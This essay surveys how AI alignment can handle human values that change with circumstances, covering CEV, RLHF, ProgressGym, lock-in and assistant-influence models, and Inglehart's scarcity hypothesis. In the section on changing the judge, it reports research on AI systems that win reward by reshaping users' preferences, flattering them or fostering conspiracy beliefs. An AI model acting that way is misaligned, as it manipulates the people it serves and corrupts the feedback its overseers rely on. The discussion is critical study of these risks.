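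Yudkowsky recognises the problem. He proposes starting with changes that don't depend on Marek's ideals, such as more knowledge and faster thinking, and asking what Marek would then regard as wisdom. The AI would extrapolate him in that direction, ask again, and repeat this until the answer stops changing. Marek would therefore hear the arguments before becoming more vengeful. But different starting points could lead to different final answers, and Yudkowsky would accept any of several as long as people end up with a good world to live in.

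He would also allow the AI to try a second order if the first produced no agreement, but not to search through every possible order, because with enough attempts it could find agreement by chance. If each of 20 procedures independently had a one-in-ten chance of producing spurious agreement, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. Arbital likewise warns against trying a dozen definitions of CEV, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

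### Disagreement that survives extrapolation

Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to disappear because they rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side wants to harm the other, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. If people still don't agree on anything, the AI should stop rather than force an answer. Arbital argues that a total lack of agreement would be suspicious, because nearly everyone would surely object to an AI killing them to make paperclips.

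People who agree about which disasters to avoid can still disagree about priorities. Nearly everyone wants both freedom and security, for example, but people differ on how much of one to give up for the other. Even equally rich societies have grown further apart in their views on some moral questions. If CEV acted only where people agreed, it would leave these questions to existing institutions, and whoever holds power now would keep deciding them.

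Giving more weight to strong wishes can protect a minority's concerns. Arbital expects that a few people who care deeply about animals could prevent the mistreatment of animals, since hardly anyone else would gain much from it. But the same weighting can reward threats. Arbital at first suggested combining people's wishes through a parliament like the one Bostrom proposed for moral uncertainty. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in that model, which assumes that if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator.

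Suppose that 1% of members would like to torture everyone else. For the others, a well-meaning dictator is worth +1 and a cruel one is worth -100. The expected value of a random dictator is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-100) = -0.01

The others would therefore accept even a settlement worth 0 to them, so the cruel minority could demand almost everything in return for not torturing them. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. Another starting point might avoid the problem, but a designer still has to choose one.

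It would be hard to check the result by asking people now whether they like it. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by changes that most Americans now regard as moral progress. The Last Judge could therefore reject a good outcome because it is unfamiliar. But if nobody checks the outcome, the AI may carry out a mistake that anyone could have spotted.

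### Who belongs in the base

Arbital gives a practical reason for including everyone alive and nobody else. It is a simple rule that people could settle on without negotiating over exceptions, and it includes everyone who could object now. The living could later give animals or the dead a say, if on reflection they would want to. Including all mammals from the start could give power to animals whose extrapolated wishes might be very strange. Young children and members of uncontacted tribes can't take part in decisions about AI, but they count because they will have to live with the result.

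A comment on the page disputes that this is the obvious choice. People could also propose including everyone who has ever lived, giving weight to future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

Arbital proposes giving these contributors a veto as a safeguard. The AI would first work out the CEV of everyone alive, then accept or reject it as a whole according to the contributors' extrapolated wishes. The contributors could therefore block a future they found horrifying, but couldn't change it to suit themselves. If the first result was rejected, the AI would repeat the process, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given the power. If the second result was rejected too, the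 AI would shut down.

The rule also makes the starting date matter. A base of adults in the six countries Inglehart first surveyed would have been considerably more materialist in 1970 than in 1999. The difference doesn't matter if extrapolation leads both populations to the same conclusions. But if extrapolation preserves some effects of upbringing, an AI that started in 1970 would have given more weight to people who grew up in depression and war.

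### Armstrong's value extrapolation

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses "value extrapolation" for a different problem. An AI may learn a goal in familiar situations and then have to apply it in new ones, where features that used to occur together no longer do. In one of his tests, an image classifier learns from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" printed on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". It then receives pictures where the word and the expression don't match. The training pictures fit two goals, sorting by expression and sorting by word, and the classifier needs to recognise both before anyone can tell it which was intended.

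In Armstrong's sense of extrapolation, the AI tries to carry a person's original goal over to a new situation, whereas in CEV the person whose wishes the AI consults also changes. Suppose Marek has always wanted a steady job, which was the only way to feed his family, and machines then make food free. An AI extrapolating his goal in Armstrong's sense would need to find out whether he wanted the job for its own sake or only for the food, but it wouldn't need to predict what he would have wanted if he had grown up rich.

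## AI alignment methods that treat human values as changing

Developers of today's chatbots train them on preferences people have expressed, without extrapolating anyone's values. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model. In both methods, the comparisons record what some people preferred at one time, so a chatbot that relies on them for years suits people only if their preferences stay the same.

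Suppose developers ask people whether a careers assistant should recommend steady jobs over interesting ones. The share who say yes falls from 70% to 60% to 50% over three years, while unemployment falls from 8% to 6% to 4%. Developers who stopped asking after the first year still aim at 70%. They could do better in three ways:

| Response | Method | Target for the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Update continually | Ask people again each year | 50%, until new answers arrive |
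| Model the direction of change | Continue the trend | 40% |
| Model why people change | Estimate the effect of unemployment | 40% if unemployment falls to 2%, 50% if it stays at 4%, 70% if it returns to 8% |

Methods that continually update an AI's estimate of human values always lag slightly behind changes in those values. Extrapolating from past trends fails when whatever drove the trend stops or reverses. Modeling the causes of value change can address both problems, but only if the model includes the right cause.

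### How stable moral judgements are over two weeks

Any of these methods can go wrong if people's answers vary for no good reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they vary by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session.

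On average, people departed from their own most frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. A single answer is less reliable than the 20% figure suggests. If Olga sees a comparison ten times and chooses Patient A eight times, 16 of the 45 pairs of her answers conflict, so a researcher who picked two of her answers at random would find a reversal more than a third of the time.

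These reversals made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on each person's choices and a version of the language model GPT-2 on everyone's choices. They compared 147 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both fairly stable with 153 people for whom both were unstable. The error rate for the unstable group was 16 percentage points higher with one of the individual networks and 5 points higher with GPT-2, which was less accurate for everyone. In three of four tests, this group's errors also increased with the number of comparisons since training.

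Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as adopting a new value after reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or inattention. An AI should follow the legitimate changes and ignore the arbitrary ones. They found more reversals in comparisons that people found difficult, and argue that the reversals are therefore more than random noise. But noise around fixed priorities would produce the same pattern. In the model of choice they use,

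ln (chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = sum of (weight of each feature × A's advantage on it)

A person chooses A 88% of the time when the choice is easy (a sum of 2), but only 55% of the time when it is hard (a sum of 0.2). She therefore departs from her usual answer 12% of the time on the easy choice and 45% of the time on the hard one, even though her weights haven't changed.

The decision rules that the researchers inferred from each session provide better evidence of real change. Rules from sessions further apart agreed less, whereas pure noise would make them disagree equally regardless of the gap. However, the correlation between agreement and the gap between sessions is weak (-0.12).

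Even a real change may not be legitimate. People who gave stable answers came to rely on fewer features over time, either because they were tired and took a shortcut or because they had worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

People can temporarily act against a value without giving it up. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager tells her to. An assistant that updated its model of her values every day might conclude that she no longer cared much about honesty. Slower updating would avoid this mistake, but the assistant would take longer to notice a real change in her values.

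Neither work includes material conditions or upbringing as a variable. The kidney study predicts choices from the patients' features, not from the participants' life circumstances, and two weeks is too short to observe the slow changes Inglehart describes.

### Learning the direction of change from old texts

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began the effort to train AI on the direction of moral change with *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI trained on today's judgements would spread today's moral mistakes and make them harder to correct. For example, an AI trained on the judgements common before slavery was abolished might have helped to preserve it.

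*ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress* trains two versions of the language model Llama 3 for each century from the 13th to the 21st, using 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022. Each model stands in for the people of its century. The paper describes a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions and summarising the answers in 19 numbers, which cover moral rules, values and views of the world.

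An AI system then has to perform three tasks:

- Follow: match the values of each century as it arrives.
- Predict: come close to the values of later centuries, using only the judgements available so far.
- Coevolve: help the stand-in for humanity to progress, when the stand-in also learns from the AI's answers.

The prediction task's scoring gives extra weight to later centuries. For each century, it adds the AI's greatest similarity to that century or any later one. An AI with similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to three successive centuries scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. With the same similarities in reverse order, it scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6. Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because they don't specify in advance which values count as progress. But the scoring treats later values as better, so if a century became more intolerant, the AI would score well by anticipating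 its intolerance.

Qiu and colleagues compared lifelong methods, which retrain the AI on each new century's judgements, with extrapolative methods, which forecast the next judgements from the trend and train on the forecast. Each century's model chooses between two answers, and the judgement is scored -1 for one and +1 for the other. If the score moves from -1 to +1, a straight-line forecast gives +3, a stronger preference for the new answer. If the score stays at +1, the forecast is also +1. A straight-line forecast can therefore reinforce a reversal that has already happened, but it never predicts a new one in any single comparison.

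The table gives the better score where Qiu and colleagues tested two variants of a method. Higher is better.

| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| First-order trend | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | failed | 36.5 |
| Second-order trend | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | failed | 39.0 |

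The lifelong and second-order methods each scored best in three columns of the results table, though a lifelong method won one of its columns only because the extrapolative systems stopped following instructions. A lifelong method also scored highest on prediction, even though it makes no forecast. The meaning of the orders is unclear. Under the published formula, the first-order method repeats the latest judgement and the second-order method continues a straight line. But the paper also describes them as first- and second-order polynomial trends, which would make the first-order method the one that continues a straight line.

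Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and report that their historical models reflect the trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the documents are in English. Time is the method's only explanatory variable, so it cannot show whether people became more tolerant because they were richer, because they were better educated or for some other reason. Each step is a century, which is longer than the period Inglehart's surveys cover.

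### Feedback between people and chatbots

The coevolve task was a first attempt to simulate lock-in, in which AI systems learn people's values and then reinforce them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a later paper by Qiu and other colleagues, defines lock-in as what happens when feedback entrenches confident false beliefs in a whole population. In its mathematical model, lock-in requires both a feedback loop and too much trust.

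For example, suppose Marek thinks a rumour is twice as likely to be true as false, and a chatbot that learned the rumour from people like him repeats it. If he treats the reply as independent evidence as strong as his own view, his odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1. The next version of the chatbot learns from its now more confident users. If he treats its reply the same way, his odds rise to 16:1, though nobody has discovered anything new. If he realised that he was hearing his own opinion again, he would stay at 2:1.

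In simulations, this kind of feedback made knowledge and values less diverse, and the loss was visible before lock-in was complete. The researchers also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions. They say this partially supports the hypothesis. But a new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the narrowing may not reflect a change in anyone's beliefs.

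The definition doesn't apply easily to value priorities, because someone who puts income before freedom isn't necessarily holding a false belief. Priorities require a different account of what goes wrong when people stop changing.

### The model of Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, offer such an account: people lose out when their values no longer suit their circumstances. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, imagine a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. For each person, the model tracks three quantities:

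- *V*, the values the person holds
- *M*, the assistant's estimate of those values
- *E*, the values that would serve the person best in the present social environment

In the simulations each of these is a list of 60 numbers, but one number is enough to show how the model works. At every step,

new *M* = *M* + *λ* × (*V* - *M*)

new *V* = *V* + *w* × (*E* - *V*) + *α* × (*M* - *V*) + influence of friends + small random change

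Here *λ* is how fast the assistant learns about the person, *w* is how fast the person learns from the environment, and *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on the person, so an assistant that knew a person's values perfectly and never affected them would have an *α* of zero.

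In non-adaptive alignment, *α* stays fixed. Suppose the environment moves by *v* at every step, and the person and the assistant eventually move at the same speed behind it. The assistant's estimate then trails the person by *v*/*λ*, so it pulls them back by *αv*/*λ* at each step. To keep moving at speed *v*, the person must learn enough from the environment to make up for this pull:

*w* × gap = *v* + *αv*/*λ*

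gap = *v* × (1 + *α*/*λ*) / *w*

The default settings are *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05. With these, the equations give the following results:

| Influence of the assistant (*α*) | How far people lag behind a steadily changing environment | Time for the remaining gap to halve after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 steps | 32 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 89 steps |

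Without influence from the assistant, people's values in the model lag 20 steps behind their environment. At the default setting, they lag 40 steps behind. In the simulations, recovery from a sudden change became much slower when *α* was above about 0.25 and *λ* was below 0.1, because the assistant then pulled people strongly towards an outdated estimate of their values. People in the model use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, so they have no reason to stop using it if both are equally out of date.

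In this model, lock-in is a long delay rather than a permanent state. Tomašev and colleagues prove that people always recover from a single shock, because the assistant's estimate eventually catches up with them and its pull disappears, so a lasting gap requires an environment that keeps changing. One simulation with *α* at 0.5 appears to show people trapped in their old values because it ends 120 steps after the shock, which is not much longer than the 89 steps the gap takes to halve at the default settings.

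Change can slow further if institutions respond to what people value, because *E* then depends partly on *V*. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from their environment, then without assistants the environment moves at half the speed it would under outside forces alone. With assistants and *α* equal to *λ*, it moves at a third of that speed.

By contrast, values that a developer builds into every assistant can make separate groups more alike even though their circumstances remain different. Suppose one group is best served by a value of +1 and another by a value of -1. If the assistants pull both groups towards 0 as strongly as learning from their surroundings pulls them towards +1 and -1, the groups end up at +0.5 and -0.5.

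In adaptive alignment, the assistant's influence falls when a person's values are far from *E* and recovers once they have caught up. In one simulation, reducing *α* alone left the assistant's estimate at the old values, so it later pulled people partway back. Also speeding up the assistant's learning prevented this. But the assistant has to know how far a person is from the values that suit them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need an indirect signal for this, and whoever chose the signal would be deciding what people ought to value.

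Their result that more influence always makes people worse off depends on two assumptions. The first is that the assistant's estimate contains only the person's own past values, so its influence can only hold them back. An assistant that offered new information or good arguments might help people adapt sooner. The second is that *E* always moves in a good direction. If a political crisis rewarded people for accepting the loss of their rights, the model would treat resistance as making them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values could protect people in such a case.

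Tomašev and colleagues also cite Inglehart on security in the formative years, but their equations have no variable for security or upbringing. Economic change can enter only as one of the things that move *E*, and everyone responds to *E* at the same rate, whatever their childhood was like. The population is fixed, so nobody dies or comes of age, and all change takes place within cohorts. They therefore limit their conclusions to periods shorter than a generation.

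### Scoring well by changing the judge

The assistants in this model influence people as a side effect. A system trained to satisfy people may also have an incentive to influence them, because it can succeed by doing what they want or by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem.

They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that takes actions step by step and receives a reward for each. They add *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person judges the system: preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model then has two main parts:

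- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward that a person in state *θ* gives when action *a* changes the world from *s* to *s*′
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* leads to world *s*′ and cognitive state *θ*′

The same action can therefore earn different rewards from the same person at different times, and the system's own actions help to determine which.

In their example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the second state, or do nothing, which returns him to the first. In his natural state he rates being shown conspiracy theories at -100, and as a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the natural Bob, the totals over three steps are:

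| Whose judgement counts | Show him conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | -100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | -300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles the first row, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. It does best by converting Bob. RLHF for chatbots resembles the last row, because people judge an answer after reading it. This may help explain why chatbots flatter their users or sound more certain than they should.

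Using Bob's initial judgement protects him if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system does best by keeping him one, even if he later happens to change his mind. Relying on a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. For example, Derek wants most of all to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one, and he then finds that he hates it.

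Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is irreversible and the system maximises reward as judged by the person's preferences at each step. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, even slightly, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by making the change. For example, if changing someone's preferences reduces reward by 100 once and then adds 1 per step, the change produces a net gain from the 102nd step. Planning only one step ahead is also unsafe, since a system may then choose clickbait that pleases people now and destroys their trust later.

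They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One objective treats a single set of preferences as correct, and they place CEV in this category. Another lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, this means the system can do nothing.

Influencing someone's preferences isn't always bad. Suppose the system encourages Bob to do physiotherapy, which he hates at first but later values. Most people would approve, even though the rewards could be exactly the same as in a case of harmful influence. To judge whether a change in preferences is legitimate, we need to know how it came about, and the rewards don't include that information.

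Carroll and colleagues don't include material security in their model, but it could be added. A person's income could be part of *s*, and the probabilities in *T* could make their priorities depend on it. An AI that administered unemployment benefits could then change people's values without trying to persuade anyone. If it gave Marek a secure income, he might put freedom first and become harder to satisfy with promises of order. A system that maximised his approval might therefore do better by keeping him insecure. The model could represent his upbringing only through his initial *θ*.

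Some evidence suggests that present AI systems can influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model changed people's views on policy. They also cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Both studies measured changes in opinions or beliefs, so they don't show that AI can change how people rank freedom and security.

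### Attempts to include the reasons for change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should set limits on that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They object that the cautious rule proposed by Carroll and colleagues would often recommend doing nothing. They describe preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values, and discuss why each changes. Their explanations include Inglehart's account of early conditions and research showing that scarcity draws attention to urgent needs.

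Their model extends that of Carroll and colleagues by separating a person's beliefs from their preferences, and what the AI does from how designers present it. The first distinction is useful because beliefs and preferences can respond differently to the same event. In Buenos Aires, for example, receiving land titles changed squatters' beliefs about money and success but had no detectable effect on their answers about how things ought to be.

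Kanwal and Tran propose that the system improve a person's well-being within constraints. One limits conflict between the layers, so that an assistant doesn't help someone earn more for their family by working so much that they never see them. Another requires that people not strongly regret what happened, judging by their final preferences. Bob's conversion would pass this test because he would be glad of it afterward, so protection has to come from separate limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs.

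Their review of the evidence includes scarcity and early life, but their model has no separate variable for either. Present material conditions could be part of the world state, while the effects of upbringing would have to be part of the person's starting preferences. They offer the model as a sketch and don't estimate it from data.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that there is a stable target for such a model to find. He writes that norms change with culture, institutions and material conditions, and that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them, which he calls "performative target shift". For instance, people who deal with AI every day may become more willing to let it act on its own. He offers no model of how material conditions change norms. Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI should follow principles chosen by a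 fair process, but Großmann argues that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. That is a real difficulty, but a process has the advantage over a fixed list of values that people can repeat it when their circumstances change.

The influence of AI also makes it harder to learn why people change. In the careers assistant example, the share who preferred steady jobs fell from 70% to 50% as unemployment fell. If many of these people had been using the assistant and it had praised interesting work, the drop could reflect its influence. Developers could test this by giving the assistant to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves later. Falling unemployment would affect both halves, so a difference would be due to the assistant. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as a departure from how preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.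 The comparison would become harder once nearly everyone used such assistants, because people without one would still live among people whose views the assistants had shaped.

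## Whether values measured now are valid for other conditions

An AI that never influenced anybody would still have to learn human values from people who grew up and live in particular circumstances. If priorities vary with circumstances, today's measurements may be a poor guide to different ones. The argument has four premises:

1. Any extrapolation of human values starts from people who grew up and live under particular conditions.
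2. What these people put first depends on those conditions.
3. Advanced AI may create conditions that no surveyed population has experienced.
4. Nobody can correct for the difference without deciding under which conditions people's values are authoritative, meaning that an AI should treat them as what those people really want.

If all four premises are true, measurements of present values aren't enough to determine what an AI should extrapolate, though they may still rule out some answers. The first premise is hard to dispute, since CEV starts from everyone now alive and chatbot developers start from the people who compare answers for them. The other three premises are more doubtful.

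### Unchanged values, new priorities

The second premise could mean that conditions change people's values, or only that they change which of several unchanged values is most urgent. As the earlier example of diminishing marginal utility showed, priorities can reverse while values stay the same. Suppose Lena's well-being depends on her material goods *m* and her expressive goods *e*, such as having a say at work:

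well-being = ln *m* + ln *e*

When she has 5 expressive goods, additional ones are worth 0.20 per unit to her. Additional material goods are worth 0.50 per unit when she has 2 but only 0.05 when she has 20, so she stops putting material goods first as she grows richer. A survey would show her changing from a materialist to a postmaterialist, but an AI that knew the formula could have predicted the change. The scarcity hypothesis alone is therefore compatible with stable values, and it makes the second premise fairly harmless.

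Lasting effects of upbringing are a bigger problem. Suppose Marek now has exactly what Lena has, 20 material and 5 expressive goods, but he grew up poor and still puts material goods first. If his well-being is *a* ln *m* + *b* ln *e*, then *a*/20 must be greater than *b*/5, so *a* must be more than four times *b*. Lena's two weights are equal, so no single pair of weights fits both people. The best evidence that early conditions have such effects is the study of job preferences by Cotofan and colleagues.

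Marek might instead have the same weights as Lena and different expectations. If he thinks there is a probability *p* that he will fall back to 2 material goods, then putting some aside is worth

(1 - *p*) × 0.05 + *p* × 0.50

per unit, which exceeds 0.20 when *p* is more than one third. He would then put material goods first because he fears losing them. If the fear is unfounded, better information would remove it, and an idealizing AI could correct his ranking without changing his values. If his weights differ, no fact about his finances would change the ranking. Researchers could try to separate the two by asking people how likely they think they are to become poor, and then checking whether upbringing still predicts the priorities of those who feel equally safe.

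One could also restore a single formula for everybody by putting childhood into it. George Stigler and Gary Becker did something similar in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), where they explained a growing love of music by an accumulated capacity to enjoy it and not by a change of taste. For Lena and Marek the formula could be

well-being = (1 + 4*h*) ln *m* + ln *e*

where *h* is 1 for people who grew up poor and 0 for everyone else. Both now have the same values in a formal sense. But an AI that wanted to idealize Marek would still have to decide whether to leave his *h* at 1 or set it to 0, so the formula doesn't remove the problem.

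### Guaranteed abundance

A model fitted to observed incomes can give very different answers outside their range. Suppose researchers have surveyed three countries and found that the percentage difference index rises by 30 points each time income quadruples. One model continues this trend, while another follows an S-shaped curve that never goes above +20:

| Income per head | Observed index | Steady trend | S-shaped curve |
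|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | -50 | -50 | -50 |
| $20,000 | -20 | -20 | -20 |
| $80,000 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| $320,000 | | +40 | +18 |
| $1,280,000 | | +70 | +20 |

Both models fit the three observations exactly. Surveying a fourth country with an income of $10,000 would hardly help distinguish them, because their predictions there differ by only 3 points, which is within the usual error of a survey. The steady trend must fail by an income of about $5 million, where it passes the highest possible score of +100, but the data don't show where it fails. Western Europe's post-war generations all scored about the same in 2006, which looks like levelling off, but Inglehart attributes this to their security having stopped rising.

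If machines did nearly all the work, income would also be a weaker measure of security than it is today. Most people who feel secure now rely on a job, a family or a welfare state funded by taxes on other people's work. With machines doing that work, people could be a hundred times richer and still depend completely on whoever controlled the machines. They might feel less secure than a Swedish civil servant does now, and the scarcity hypothesis would then predict more materialism, despite their wealth.

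When material and expressive goods are plentiful, some other good may be scarce. Suppose well-being also depends on recognition from other people, with a third term ln *r*. If material and expressive goods both rise to 100 and recognition stays at 5, an extra unit of recognition is worth 0.20, and an extra unit of either of the others is worth 0.01. People would put recognition first, but a survey couldn't detect this if its only options were maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Recognition is also harder to produce in quantity than food, because people partly want to have more of it than others.

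Advanced AI might also help people change themselves. Suppose parents can choose a genetic change that makes their children less inclined to dehumanize enemies, and nearly all choose it. Fifty years later, surveys would show much more tolerance, though nobody had become more secure or heard a better argument. No relationship between income and values in today's data could predict that. Persuasion by AI could also alter values without any change in biology.

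Even a very capable AI might be unable to predict far ahead how a society's values will change. It would have to predict what the society's other AI systems will discover, which could take about as much computing as making the discoveries. Small errors could also grow, as they do in weather forecasts. The AI might be able to offer only a wide range of possible future values, and somebody would have to decide how to combine them.

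### If abundance ends

In the earlier model of value change, a population that has always been secure scores +10 on the index. If it suddenly loses its wealth, its score falls by 10 points at once because people are no longer secure, and by another 20 over about sixty years as those who had secure childhoods die. During those years, many adults in the now-poor society would rank freedom higher than expected for their circumstances.

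This calculation assumes that losing security reverses the effect of gaining it. The formerly communist countries did move back towards survival values when their economies collapsed in the 1990s. But many people there remembered hardship, and after a century of guaranteed abundance nobody would remember it. People without that memory might panic and become far more materialist than people in any poor society today, or they might take plenty so much for granted that they failed to build up reserves.

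In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that abundance is likely to be a brief exception. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, while our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Economic growth must therefore eventually become very slow, but populations could keep growing until most people lived near subsistence. People in rich countries now have few children, but some groups in those countries, such as the Hutterites, have many. If such a group makes up 0.1% of a population and grows 2% a year faster than everyone else, it becomes the majority in about 350 years.

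That assumes the group's children keep its customs, which is uncertain if their values respond to wealth like everyone else's. Hanson also allows that strong central controls could prevent the outcome. A reader's comment on the essay similarly says that whoever is in charge will probably restrict reproduction where it causes them problems. An AI able to guarantee abundance could probably enforce such a limit, so whether scarcity returns may depend more on politics than on the arithmetic of population growth. The third premise requires only a reasonable chance that future conditions will be far richer or, after long abundance, far poorer than any yet surveyed, so it could hold even if Hanson's forecast is wrong.

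### Whether deprivation distorts what people want

The fourth premise is a problem because it isn't obvious which conditions make people good judges of their own interests. One candidate is security, because deprived people may stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, unlike that of someone who deliberately learns to be content with less.

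The economist Amartya Sen cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India tended to be more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water but didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. After they learned otherwise from a government programme, they began to demand better services. Nussbaum concludes that everyone should have certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over their surroundings, whether or not they now ask for them.

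These cases are good evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live, but weaker evidence that poor people's priorities are mistaken. The women in Andhra Pradesh lacked information, and CEV would supply it without changing anything else about them. Someone who knows all the facts and has still given up is a harder case for CEV.

A low ranking for freedom can also have two causes. Marek may put food before having a say because he is hungry, as the formula with unchanged weights predicts, or because he has decided that people like him will never be listened to. More food would change his ranking in the first case, and a real chance to be heard would change it in the second. An AI that dismissed both answers as products of poverty would overrule Marek's own judgment that he needs food most when he is hungry. Adapting to poverty can also make people less materialist, as it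 may have done among the squatters in Buenos Aires who had no title to their land.

Elster suggests that a preference based on real learning shouldn't disappear when circumstances change back. Suppose Olga moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer city life. If she returns to the village and soon prefers village life again, her preference for the city was probably a habit. If she still prefers the city, she may have learned something about it.

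This test is useful for priorities only when a person's needs are the same before and after. Under the formula, if Lena fell from 20 material goods back to 2, she would put material goods first again, even though nothing had ever distorted her values. The test also can't compare childhoods, because each person has only one, and people who have been both rich and poor are in different positions depending on which came first.

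### Whether scarcity keeps values realistic

Hanson's essay suggests the opposite. He argues that people near subsistence can't sustain beliefs and values that harm them, so their behaviour usually suits the world they live in. Richer people are protected by their wealth, so they can live long and happily while acting on strange ideas. His examples include spending on medicine that doesn't improve health and having far fewer children than they could afford.

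He also suggests that humans evolved to spend more on morals, charity and leisure in good times, because reputation and allies are among the few investments that last until bad times return. If so, the interest in self-expression Inglehart found among secure people may partly be a way of impressing others. Inglehart's surveys can't rule this out, because a person who values free speech for its own sake and one who wants to appear to would choose the same goals.

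In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson revised the argument. He thinks he had focused too much on delusions and too little on the decline in variety between cultures, the weaker selection among them and the faster change within them. He also regrets not considering how painful a return to stronger selection might be.

Both versions explain which values survive, but surviving doesn't make a value authoritative. Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean, roughly, that a behaviour helps people leave descendants. A couple who have one child and spend their savings on travel may be acting non-adaptively without being mistaken about anything they care about. Hanson's argument does give a reason to check whether secure people's priorities rest on false beliefs that wealth keeps them from discovering. If Lena ranks income low only because she thinks prosperity can never end, her ranking rests on a false belief,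 as Marek's does if he overestimates the chance of ruin.

### Whether each age has the values it needs

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris explains a society's values by how it obtains energy. His theory covers the last 20,000 years in three stages: foraging, farming and fossil fuels. Each source of energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and each kind of society rewards particular values. Most people today think democracy and gender equality are good and violence and inequality of wealth are bad, but Morris argues that most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite.

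As Connor Pitetti explains in his review *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2017), communities whose values suited farming were more likely to survive. Nearly all farming societies therefore ended up with similar values, without farmers having to work out which ones would be useful. Morris summarises the result as "each age gets the thought it needs". He expects a new energy revolution to make many values people now cherish obsolete.

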